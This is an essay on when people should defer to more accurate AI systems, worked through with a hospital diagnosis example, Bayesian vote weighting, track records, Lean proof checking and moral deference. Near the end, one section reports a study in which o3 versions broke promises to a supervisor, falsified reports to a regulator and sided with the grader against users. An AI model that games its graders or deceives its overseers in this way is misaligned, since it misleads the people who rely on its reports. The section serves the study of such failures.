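Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems can't be experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They also argue that a person who successfully makes a system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. According to *New Publication*, a summary of their article by the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics (IBME), AI on its own can hold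 only weak authority, and only in certain contexts. Mizrahi (2025) argues in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can't be authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. Majszak and Sartori (2026), replying to a different critic in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert.

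The track-record argument doesn't depend on who is right about this, because it relies only on how often a source is correct. Constantin and Grundmann's argument also requires that the source has already considered the layperson's evidence. The hospital's doctor can usually assume that a senior colleague has asked about the patient's history, but a system that receives only an image doesn't have that information. It therefore gives her less reason to set aside what she knows than an equally accurate colleague would. If the hospital connects the system to the patient's full record, she will have fewer reasons of her own to add.

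### Lange's four conditions

Lange sides with Hauswald in calling these systems artificial epistemic authorities. He understands why people might want to replace their own reasons with a system's answers, which is known as pre-emption, since some systems are very accurate and don't get tired. But he thinks the objections to pre-emption are stronger for AI than for human experts. Users who know a system's record may wrongly assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. A human expert's hesitation or poor logic can reveal that something is wrong, while many systems give no such signs. And if a system gives no reasons for its answer, a doctor who gives up her own reasons gets no new ones to replace them.

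Lange therefore proposes a version of the total evidence view, in which the user (U) should withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds. The table gives an example of each condition and the closest limit that Grundmann places on pre-emption.

| Lange's condition | Example at the hospital | Grundmann's nearest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the system's validated domain | The hospital tested the system only on adults, and the patient is six | Experts have authority only within their field |
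| Signs of unreliability: evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | Biopsies show that the system keeps missing one kind of tumour | Independent evidence can show that a source is untrustworthy |
| Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable person or system disagrees | A second system with an equally good record finds the scan clear | Laypeople may reject an expert whom most other experts contradict |
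| Novel evidence: the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The patient mentions an old injury that could explain the shadow | An expert's word does not replace reasons the expert seems to have overlooked |

The rule then ends: "Otherwise, U defers".

In practice, this is pre-emption in most cases. Suppose the doctor reads a scan as clear, the system flags it, and none of the four conditions applies. Lange and Grundmann would both have her believe the flag. Lange says that the doctor's own reasons still contribute, but they don't change what she believes. They could at most make her a little less confident, which might matter if she were deciding whether to repeat the scan before ordering a biopsy. Lange's rule covers only whether to believe a claim or its opposite, so it gives no guidance on how confident she should be.

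*The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* argues that some qualified versions of pre-emption can't explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. Lange's rule can explain this, but only when one of his conditions applies.

The two accounts could still differ on recurring errors. Suppose the doctor sees what looks like an obvious tumour on ten scans in a month, and the system flags none of them. On Grundmann's account, she can't use her own readings to show that the system is unreliable, and must wait for biopsies or another independent check. Lange doesn't say whether her readings count as evidence of recurring errors. If they do, his rule gives her judgement a larger role, but a doctor who reads scans poorly would often suspend deference when the system was right.

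The condition about novel evidence raises a similar problem. If nobody can tell which features of an image a system relied on, a doctor could say of almost any scan that the system may have missed what she saw. A workable test would be whether the system received the information. Something the patient told her would count as novel evidence if it isn't in the system's data, but a shadow visible in the image would not.

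### What the user still has to judge

Under Lange's conditions, the doctor still has real work to do, but little of it involves reading scans. She must know which patients the hospital tested the system on to spot a domain mismatch, and follow up on how patients fared to spot recurring errors. When a colleague disagrees with the system, she has to decide whether he is reliable enough for his opinion to count, and a colleague who is right in 70% of cases is not reliable enough. Novel evidence is the most demanding condition, because she must talk to the patient and know enough medicine to see that an old injury could explain a shadow.

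A system with a known fault can still be worth relying on. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* mentions an AI-enabled washing machine that consistently underestimates how long its cycle will take. An owner who notices that the estimate is always ten minutes short can add ten minutes. The paper holds that a technology's authority is legitimate when people sufficiently understand what it does.

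Even careful users can misjudge when to defer. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes deferring because it is easiest from deferring because misleading signs of reliability seem to justify it, and describes the second as especially damaging. If a system displays "97% confident" beside each flag, but that figure has little to do with how often the flags are correct, a doctor who conscientiously checks it will be misled. She needs evidence of reliability that doesn't come from the system.

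Lange argues that his account helps experts keep their skills, because they must stay alert to the four conditions. This seems too hopeful. A doctor could spend years checking where the hospital tested the system, following its error rate and listening carefully to her patients without studying a scan closely. She would keep much of her medical judgement but could lose the ability to read scans.

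Grundmann's advice to pupils would protect that ability better, although he defends pre-emption and Lange rejects it. The doctor could read each scan before seeing the system's answer, write down her conclusion, and then believe the system anyway unless she had independent grounds for doubt. When the biopsy results arrived, she could see whether she or the system had been right. This would take almost as long as reading the scans without the system, so a hospital that bought the system to save time might not allow it.

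## When does a less accurate person's judgement still improve the decision?

If a doctor records her reading of each scan before she sees the AI system's answer, the hospital has two opinions on every scan. Her reading is less accurate than the system's, but it can still help. How much it helps depends on how the hospital uses it and whether she and the system tend to make the same mistakes.

### Two readings of one scan

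Suppose that half of the patients are ill, and that the doctor and the system are each as accurate on ill patients as on healthy ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that she reads 70% of scans correctly whether or not the system has got them right. Over 1,000 scans, the results would be:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 630 | 70 |
| Doctor wrong | 270 | 30 |

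They agree on 660 scans, and the system is right on 630 of those, or about 95%. They disagree on 340, and the system is right on 270, or about 79%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence, gives the same figures for a single patient. Before anyone reads the scan, the odds of illness are 1 to 1. A flag from the system multiplies them by 9, because it flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If the doctor also thinks the patient is ill, her reading multiplies the odds by 7/3, to 21 to 1. If she thinks the scan is clear, it multiplies them by 3/7 instead, to 27 to 7.

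The system's diagnosis is still the more probable one in both cases, so her opinion never reverses it. But her opinion does change how confident the hospital should be, which can determine whether it should order a further test. Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 1 unit, and a test that would reveal the correct diagnosis costs 0.1 units. If the hospital follows the system and tests nobody, its 100 mistakes cost 100 units. Testing everyone also costs 100 units. If it tests only the 340 patients on whom the doctor and the system disagree, the tests cost 34 units and the 30 remaining mistakes cost 30. Using the doctor's opinion to choose whom to test therefore cuts the total cost by more than a third, to 64 units.

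Her reading can even settle the diagnosis if the illness is rarer. If one patient in ten is ill, the odds of illness start at 1 to 9 and rise only to 1 to 1 when the AI flags a scan, so her reading determines which diagnosis is more likely. A hospital that diagnosed illness only when both of them saw it would be right on 936 scans in 1,000 instead of 900. It would also miss 37 of the 100 ill patients instead of ten, so the rule would be an improvement only if a missed illness did less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a false alarm.

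### Three doctors against one system

Several doctors who disagree with the system can outweigh it. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a group choosing between two answers that are equally likely beforehand. If the members' errors are independent, the most accurate method is a vote in which each person's weight is proportional to

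log(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is that person's probability of being right. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush had already reached this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), which assumes that the judges have "identical objectives" and differ only in ability.

With natural logarithms, the system's weight is about 2.20 and the doctor's is 0.85. Two dissenting doctors who are each right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 1.69, too little to overturn the system's answer, but three have 2.54, which is enough. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, give the equivalent rule of multiplying the odds on each side and choosing the side with the larger product. Here the three doctors' product is (7/3)³, or about 12.7, against the system's 9, so when all three dissent, they are right about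 59% of the time. Following them in those cases would raise the hospital's accuracy only from 90% to 91%, because three independent doctors rarely all dissent.

Weaker judges are more useful when stronger ones disagree with each other. Shapley and Grofman's example could describe a hospital with two independent systems, each right 90% of the time, and three doctors, each right only 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right in 87.7% of cases, which is worse than one system alone. But if the systems decide whenever they agree, and the doctors' majority vote breaks the tie when they don't, accuracy rises to 92.7%.

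A person's influence depends on who else is voting, even though her weight depends only on her own accuracy. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the group does best if the third decides alone. If the first improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule. The second person's vote can now change the decision, although her accuracy hasn't changed. *Are Two Better than One* states that, in general, a majority of three beats the best judge if any two people's weights add up to more than the third's.

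### Shared mistakes

These results depend heavily on people making their errors independently. If two of the three doctors copy the third on more than about one scan in 21, their unanimous dissent no longer outweighs the system. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating people with correlated errors as a single bloc, with a weight based on how often the bloc is right, so three doctors who always copied one another would count as one.

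The doctor's mistakes may also overlap with the system's, perhaps because both misread the same blurred images. In the table, she correctly reads 70 of the 100 scans that the system gets wrong. If she read only 25 of them correctly, but was still right on 700 scans overall, the system would be right 90% of the time whether she agreed with it or not, so the hospital couldn't use her opinion to decide when to trust it. If she read only ten of them correctly, with the same overall total, the system would be right on 95% of the scans where they disagreed and 88% of those where they agreed. A hospital that ordered further tests only after disagreements would then be testing the patients whose scans the system was less likely to have misread.

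The system is right in most disagreements, however much their errors overlap, because it gets 200 more scans right than she does and that whole gap comes from scans on which they disagree. Her overrides can therefore raise accuracy only if she chooses them selectively.

### Combining two measurements

When the doctor and the system estimate a quantity, such as the width of a tumour, the hospital can choose a figure between their two answers. If neither tends to measure too high or too low, the weight on the person's estimate that makes the variance of the error as small as possible is

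*w* = (σ_a² − ρσ_aσ_h) / (σ_a² + σ_h² − 2ρσ_aσ_h).

Here σ_a and σ_h are the standard deviations of the system's and the person's errors, which measure the typical size of those errors. ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are unrelated. The system's estimate gets the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Bates and Granger proposed this method in 1969, and the best combination never has a larger error variance than the best single forecast.

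Suppose the system's typical error is 1 mm and the doctor's is 2 mm. If their errors are unrelated, the best estimate gives her measurement a weight of 0.2 and the system's a weight of 0.8. When the system measures a tumour at 20 mm and she measures it at 25 mm, the best estimate is 21 mm. This weighting reduces the variance of the error from 1, for the system alone, to 0.8. A simple average would raise it to 1.25, which is worse than ignoring her measurement.

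If the correlation is 0.5, her weight falls to zero, and above that it becomes negative. At 0.8 it is −1/3, and the best estimate for the same tumour is about 18.3 mm, which is further from her figure than the system's answer is. The weight is negative because she tends to make the same errors as the system, only larger, so if her measurement is higher than the system's, both are probably too high.

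In practice, the hospital would have to estimate the weight from past cases. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the weight adds to the error of the combined forecast, which is why estimated weights often do worse than an equal average. In the tumour example with unrelated errors, a typical error of 0.2 in the weight would cancel the whole gain. When errors are highly correlated, keeping the weight between 0 and 1 adds a small bias but makes the result much less variable. A hospital with few past cases would therefore be unwise to use a negative weight and might do best to rely on the system alone.

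### The broken leg

In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula for predicting whether a professor would go to the cinema on a given evening. The formula gives a probability of 90%, but the person using it learns that the professor has just broken his leg. She should ignore the formula, however good its record, because that record is little evidence of how well it predicts when the professor has a broken leg. In a broken-leg case, a person knows a decisive fact that the procedure does not take into account. The hospital's doctor faces such a case if the system reports a lump in a patient's chest and she notices that the patient forgot to take off a pendant that hangs in exactly that place.

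Most reasons for doubt are weaker than this. Before any such reason is considered, the odds that the system is right are 9 to 1. If all mistakes are equally harmful, a reason therefore justifies an override only if it arises more than nine times as often when the system is wrong as when it is right. The doctor's own reading is not strong enough, because if her errors are independent of the system's, she disagrees with 70% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, a ratio of only 2.3.

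Her knowledge of the pendant is valuable only if she can tell it apart from a hunch. Suppose she finds 20 cases like the pendant in 1,000 scans, and is right in 18 of them. The number of correct diagnoses rises from 900 to 916. If she also acts on her strong impressions, which lost 20 correct diagnoses in the track-record example, the number falls to 896, and the hospital would have done better to forbid overrides.

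The test is easier to pass when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose again that half of the patients are ill, and that the system finds a scan clear but the doctor thinks it shows illness. The patient has about a 21% chance of being ill, so a biopsy is worthwhile if a missed illness does more than about 4 times the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor also finds the scan clear, the chance of illness is about 4.5%, and a biopsy is worthwhile only if a missed illness does more than 21 times the harm. When the ratio of harms is between about 4 and 21, the doctor's reading determines whether a patient whom the system has cleared should have a biopsy.

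### A critic that is usually right

A hospital might instead let doctors make the diagnosis but require them to withdraw any that the system rejects. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that automatic deference of this kind can suppress good reasoning, even if the critic is highly reliable. (An epistemically akratic agent believes something while also believing that it isn't justified in doing so.)

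Agolli imagines an AI agent that has reached 1,000 conclusions, and an outside evaluator that has warned against every one. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 900 conclusions rest on bad reasoning and 100 on good reasoning. The agent also has an internal signal, such as a measure of confidence, which is present for 95 of the good conclusions and 45 of the bad ones. Suppose the agent gains a point for each good conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each bad one. It scores zero if it drops them all, minus 800 if it keeps them all, and 50 if it keeps only those with the signal.

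The critic is a separate part of the agent that judges whether the agent's conclusions are justified. It can't use the signal but has some evidence of its own. It judges 920 of the 1,000 conclusions correctly, but the agent would have dropped most of those 920 anyway. Of the 140 conclusions the agent would keep, the critic rejects 101, and 57 of those 101 rest on good reasoning. If the agent dropped every conclusion the critic rejected, its score would fall from 50 to 37.

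The example supports the hospital's doctor less than it might seem to. The agent's signal sorts 950 of the conclusions correctly, so a veto would give the final decision to the less accurate judge, but the hospital's doctor is less accurate than the system that would overrule her. Agolli's argument would apply to a colleague who reads scans better than the system, or to the doctor herself on any kind of scan where she is the better reader. To find out whether it applies, the hospital would need to know who is usually right when the system rejects a doctor's diagnosis, which it can't learn from the system's overall accuracy.

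Agolli doesn't recommend ignoring the critic. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 38 of the 39 the critic approves are good, compared with 57 of the 101 it rejects. If checking a conclusion deducts a fifth of a point and always catches a bad one before the agent reports it, it's worth checking the 101 but not the 39. Like the doctor's dissent, the critic's is useful because it shows which cases to check.

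Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet measured a signal of sound reasoning in a real AI system. But there is evidence that self-criticism can do harm. In research Agolli cites, language models that reviewed their own answers without outside feedback changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse.

### Letting the expert decide

A person might go beyond consulting an expert and let the expert choose for her. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, work out when she should want to. Their answer depends on what they call total trust. A person totally trusts an expert if, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

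E(*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*,

where E is the person's own estimate. For example, if she learned only that the system expects a patient to live for at least five more years, she would expect at least five years too. She doesn't have to adopt the expert's exact figures. *Local trust* describes an expert called Alice who is overconfident when she is 75% sure of something, but whose choices would still turn out at least as well, on average, as those a person would make without her.

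Dorst and colleagues prove that a person totally trusts an expert if and only if, for any decision, she expects to do at least as well using the expert's probabilities as using her own. They also prove that she totally trusts an expert's estimate of a quantity if and only if she expects it to be more accurate than her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A better score on one common measure is therefore not enough to establish total trust.

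A person can trust an expert about how likely each outcome is and still have reason to make the decision herself. Dorst and colleagues give an example of a gamble that gains 29 units in one outcome, loses 3 in another and loses 13 in the third. The person trusts the expert's probabilities in the sense that if she learned the expert found something likely, she would find it likely too. The expert might hold any of three opinions and would accept the gamble under each of them, but she expects it to lose 0.26 units on average, so she should keep this decision for herself.

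The theorem assumes a finite number of possibilities and covers every decision that could depend on them. People rarely trust anyone so broadly. For trust limited to one question, Dorst and colleagues proved that anyone who prefers the expert's decisions must totally trust the expert on that question. They conjectured the converse but did not prove it.

The person's own estimates must also reflect everything she knows. Once the doctor has seen the pendant, she no longer expects the system's diagnosis to be better than hers, so total trust fails. The theorem compares letting the expert decide with deciding without the expert's help. Someone who reasons well can expect to do at least as well as under either arrangement if she hears the expert's opinion and then decides for herself, because she can still choose what the expert would have chosen.

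Most importantly, the expert must choose by the person's aims, because in the theorem each option's value is its value to the person who is deferring. Suppose a system correctly predicts that a throat cancer patient would live eight more years without her voice after surgery, or six with it after radiotherapy. She values a year without her voice at 0.6 of a year with it, so surgery is worth 4.8 years to her and radiotherapy is worth six. A system designed to choose the longest life would pick surgery. She could fully trust its predictions and still have good reason to refuse its choice. If the hospital gave the system her valuation, it would pick radiotherapy, but she would first have to decide how much her voice was worth to her.

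## How can people tell that a system decides better than they do?

The hospital's doctor has good reason to rely on the system if it really is right in 90% of cases. But somebody had to measure that figure, and the doctor had to decide whether to believe it. One could argue, then, that people can never give up their judgement entirely, because choosing whom to trust is itself a judgement.

### One judgement, made once

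The argument is right that deference starts with a person's own judgement, but people needn't keep judging after that. The doctor judged the system once and then followed 9,000 flags. A patient could even adopt a rule of doing whatever a medical system recommends, including when she asks it whether to keep following it. She would then have used her own judgement once, to give up all her later judgements about her treatment and the system.

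The rule is still bad, because she judged the system as it was on the day she chose it. Suppose each year brings a 5% chance that an update or a change in her health makes the system a worse guide than her doctor. The chance that this happens within ten years is about 40%. She can't find out by asking the system, because an unreliable system could easily report that it was working well. She would need to get evidence from somewhere else and judge it.

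Most people leave it to others to check whether a system decides better than they do. Few patients check that a medicine is safe, because they trust a regulator to do it. That is reasonable as long as somebody at the regulator is still checking, much as Lange's four conditions require a user to do. If the regulators also left the checking to others, nobody would notice when the system got worse.

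### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because she doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that she may have her own reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. He listed five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their ratings and credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

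A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thought this was a real but inconclusive sign of greater knowledge. He was warier of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce those too. Chatbots reply fluently within seconds whether or not they are right, so their fluency is almost no evidence that they are. A chatbot may also be able to produce a plausible rebuttal to a true claim, which makes winning an argument a weaker sign of knowledge in a chatbot than in a person.

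Counting heads can mislead as well. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. By Bayes' rule, when sources X and Y both assert a claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by

[P(X asserts it | true) / P(X asserts it | false)] × [P(Y agrees with X | true) / P(Y agrees with X | false)],

where the second fraction covers only cases in which X has asserted the claim. A blind follower agrees whether the claim is true or false, so the second fraction is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. If the hospital's system flags a scan, the odds of illness rise ninefold. If a thousand copies of the same system flag it too, the odds are still only nine times higher. Suppose another company's system would agree with 95% of the first system's correct flags and 60% of its mistaken ones. Its agreement would raise the multiplier to about 14, whereas an equally accurate and fully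 independent system would raise it to 81.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2023) objects that agreement between sources that aren't independent can sometimes count for more than Goldman allows, and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. For example, if followers chose their guru because he was usually right, their choice would be some evidence in his favour, and Goldman's rule might fail. Hospitals that bought an AI system have made a choice of this kind, but copies of the system have not.

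Credentials are less informative about AI systems than about people. A medical exam tests a small sample of what a doctor needs to know, and examiners rely on long experience showing that people who pass can usually do much else, such as notice that a patient is getting worse. Because that experience is with human candidates, an AI system's pass is weaker evidence of abilities that the exam doesn't test.

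Evidence about interests remains useful, at least when it concerns the company selling the system. Goldman cites research which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. For the same reason, a hospital should be careful with accuracy figures from a system's developer.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. He argued that a novice who can't judge an expert's answer when it is given may be able to check it later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Track records work as well for AI as for people, because nobody needs to know how the system reached its answers. But the right answers have to become known, and how soon that happens varies greatly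 by subject.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes check an answer without knowing anything about its source. Proof assistants, of which Lean is the best known, are programs that check each step of a proof written in a formal language. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

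*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), notes from a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains that a small trusted program called the kernel checks proofs from untrusted sources. A mathematician therefore has to trust the kernel but not the AI that wrote the proof. If an AI system fails in 99 of every 100 attempts to prove a theorem, and its attempts are independent, it has about a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 300 attempts, and the kernel will reject the invalid ones. A hospital could not use a system that misread 99 of every 100 scans, because it has no equivalent program to identify the correct readings.

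People were already using AI this way in early 2026. *Lean* (De Moura, 2026), a talk by the program's creator, describes how the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon resolved a problem that carried a $1,000 Erdős prize. They wrote, "We used ChatGPT to vibe code a Lean proof," meaning that the AI wrote the code from instructions in ordinary language. Lean FRO, the organisation behind Lean, lists another system, AxiomProver, that solved eight of the 12 problems in the Putnam mathematics competition.

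The method also works for software. In another talk, *Lean* (2026), de Moura reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training in proving theorems converted zlib, a data compression library, into Lean. It then proved that the code was correct for every possible input, which testing could not have shown.

People still have to judge whether the computer has checked the right statement. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. If someone left out "positive" when entering the theorem into Lean, an AI could immediately refute the resulting statement, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The kernel would accept the refutation, even though Fermat's theorem is true. A proof that a program is correct likewise depends on someone defining "correct" properly.

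A mathematician who accepts a verified proof without reading it also gives something up, because she knows that the theorem is true but may not know why. In Wolff's terms, she is relying on an explorer's report instead of following the argument herself. But she has taken very little on trust, and she can still read the proof if she wants to understand it.

### Forecasts and diagnoses

Most decisions don't come with a proof, so people have to rely on track records. Records build up fastest when the same kind of question comes up often and the answer is known soon, as with tomorrow's weather. A record also needs to be fairly long. If a system has read 27 of 30 scans correctly, its score is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval, a standard range of plausible values for its true accuracy, runs from about 74% to 97%. With 900 correct readings out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%.

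A long record can still mislead if the hospital checks only some of the answers. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are ill, and the hospital does a biopsy only when the system flags a scan. The system flags 450 ill patients and 50 healthy ones, so the biopsies show that 90% of its flags are right. A worse system might flag the same 50 healthy patients but only 300 ill ones. The biopsies would still confirm 86% of its flags, although it had missed 200 ill patients instead of 50.

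The hospital could tell the two systems apart by following up 100 randomly chosen patients whom the system had cleared. It would find about ten ill patients with the better system and 31 with the worse one. Some of this follow-up would be unpleasant, and most of the patients would not need it. A hospital that trusted its system completely would see no reason to follow patients up, and so would lose its best evidence that the trust was justified.

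### Rare and distant outcomes

Track records help much less with rare events. Suppose one system estimates a 1% chance each year that a dam will collapse, and another estimates 2%. After 50 years without a collapse, the evidence favours the first system by odds of only about 1.7 to 1. The odds would reach 20 to 1 only after almost 300 years without a collapse. A collapse in the first year would favour the second system by just 2 to 1. The town below the dam has to decide whether to rebuild it well before the record is long enough to tell which system is more accurate.

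Distant outcomes raise a similar problem. People who were adults in 2000 won't live to see Goldman's eclipse, but they can trust the prediction because astronomers have used the same methods to predict many earlier eclipses. Predictions about societies rarely have a track record like this. Even if a system forecast next month's unemployment accurately for ten years, that would be weak evidence that it could predict how a change to schools would affect the country in 2080. And if the country made the change, nobody could observe what would have happened without it.

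For decisions like these, people can look at a system's reasoning and at its record on shorter-term events, but both are indirect evidence. Handover would be among the hardest decisions to check, since it would be unprecedented and its results would take decades to appear.

### Good scores and good aims

A track record shows how a system performed when people measured it, and the system may have done well for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI system for detecting pneumonia that had learned to recognise the hospital where an X-ray was taken instead of features of the disease. Such a system could do well in tests at those hospitals and badly at a new one.

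Language models can learn a different shortcut. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. One model might learn to do what its developers want, while another might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both models behave the same way and get the same scores.

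Højmark and his colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, designed an experiment to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what the grader and the leaders wanted, so that the copies would have no AI behaviour to imitate.

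Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents made a difference of 16 percentage points to the early version and 78 to the late one, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. A tester who saw only the right-hand column would have concluded that the late version was more honest, because it broke fewer promises there.

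Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator. They also tested trivial preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. When the documents set any two of those three against each other, the results changed much less over training. This makes it unlikely that later versions were simply absorbing the documents better.

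The researchers tested the method on models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. It usually identified which of these a model had been trained to please, but on three of four evaluations the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The main results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in other ways. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce this problem, but it can't show how common the problem is in products that have also had safety training.

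This makes a good record a weaker reason to trust a system in future. A hospital that uses a language model to plan treatment might get excellent results on everything its auditors measure and worse results on everything else. Surprise checks would help only if the model couldn't recognise them. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The worry hardly applies to a simple program that only sorts images, since it has no beliefs about graders. It also matters much less for a proof in Lean, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on the aims of the system that wrote it.

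### Moral questions

Suppose a patient at the hospital carries a gene that greatly increases the risk of cancer. Her sister may carry it too, but the patient forbids the hospital to tell her. The doctor knows the medical facts and asks an AI system whether she should tell the sister anyway. The system recommends telling her. No biopsy or other medical test can show whether that recommendation was right.

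In *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), the philosopher Sarah McGrath discusses why deferring to others about morality seems strange. Most people would take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong, and to stop eating it, only because she says so. Yet if moral questions have true answers, and some people are better at finding them, it is hard to see why deferring about morality should be stranger than deferring about medicine.

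One explanation for why moral deference seems odd is that people usually have no reason to think their friends know better. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) gives the example of whether to eat meat, which a person can work out as well as their friend can. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* similarly compares moral deference to deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than oneself. If this were the whole explanation, deferring to a machine that was clearly better than people at moral questions would not be odd.

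But people may find it very hard to tell that a machine decides better than they do. In a summary of her book *Moral Knowledge*, McGrath (2023) accepts that people can sometimes have good reason to adopt someone else's moral view, but argues that judging another person's moral reliability usually takes one's own moral reasoning. People tend to credit someone with unusually good moral judgement when that person agrees with them, and they usually lack the independent tests available in other subjects. A slave owner in 1780 who judged a moral adviser by whether it agreed with him would have rated it lower for condemning slavery.

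This problem may have a partial solution. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) retells Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. He could sometimes see that a subtle remark was sexist once women had explained why, but he couldn't identify the next one himself. Jones thinks he should have taken the women's word even when he couldn't see their reasons. The cases he did come to understand could give him something like a track record for the women, much as Goldman's novice can check a predicted eclipse on the day. An AI system could build up a record with its users in the same way. But a system that was merely very persuasive would build up the same record, because its users would also come to feel that it had been right.

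Hills has a different objection to moral deference, which applies even if the adviser is always right. She distinguishes knowing that something is right from understanding why. Someone with moral understanding can follow an explanation, give it in her own words and reach the right conclusion in similar cases. Suppose the doctor's next patient carries a gene for a disease that nobody can prevent or treat. If the doctor understood that she should warn the first sister because it could save the sister's life, she will see that this case may be different. If she only knows that the machine recommended the warning, she will have to ask it again.

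Hills also argues that a morally worthy action is a right action done for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him it was right has done the right thing, but his action has no moral worth because he didn't respond to what makes it right. Similarly, McGrath argues that a person who takes a moral view entirely on trust can't give reasons for it when others ask. The doctor would be in this position if her patient asked why she had broken confidentiality.

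*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that moral testimony provides knowledge without understanding, but questions whether people would understand any more by ignoring reliable testimony. Hills herself allows that people whose judgement is poor or biased may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2019) argues that if someone can't learn a moral fact any other way without great sacrifice, it may almost always be right to defer, even though it would have been better to reach the same knowledge without deferring.

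On Hills's view, the doctor should ask the machine for reasons and argue with it, instead of asking for a verdict. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain moral understanding from testimony when the testimony is cooperative and they do not merely defer. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions might provide such testimony, but a program that displays only "tell" or "don't tell" could not. However, nobody can understand why an action is right if it is wrong, so a convincing explanation of a mistaken answer would give the doctor only the feeling of understanding.

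David Enoch focuses on the people a mistake would harm. In *Moral Deference*, he argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this duty sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. Suppose the doctor answers 70% of questions like this one correctly and the machine answers 90% correctly. By following the machine, she cuts her risk of wronging the patient or the sister from 30% to 10%. If she refuses because she wants to act on her own understanding, other people bear the extra risk.

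Enoch accepts that something about moral deference is still "fishy", and explains this by the emotions that usually go with moral judgements. People expect a good doctor to care about the sister herself, not only about doing whatever turns out to be right. A doctor who defers may lack that concern, but she might still be right to defer.

If his argument is right, people have a duty to follow a machine when they have good reason to think it is morally more reliable than they are. McGrath's argument shows how hard it would be to get that reason. Suppose the doctor can't tell whether the machine is right about 90% of such questions or only 50%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should follow it only if she thinks there is at least an even chance that the 90% figure is the true one. She may also be able to reduce the risk without settling that question. She can't take back what she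 tells the sister, but if the danger isn't immediate, she can wait and talk to the patient again tomorrow.

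## What happens when people work with a system more accurate than they are?

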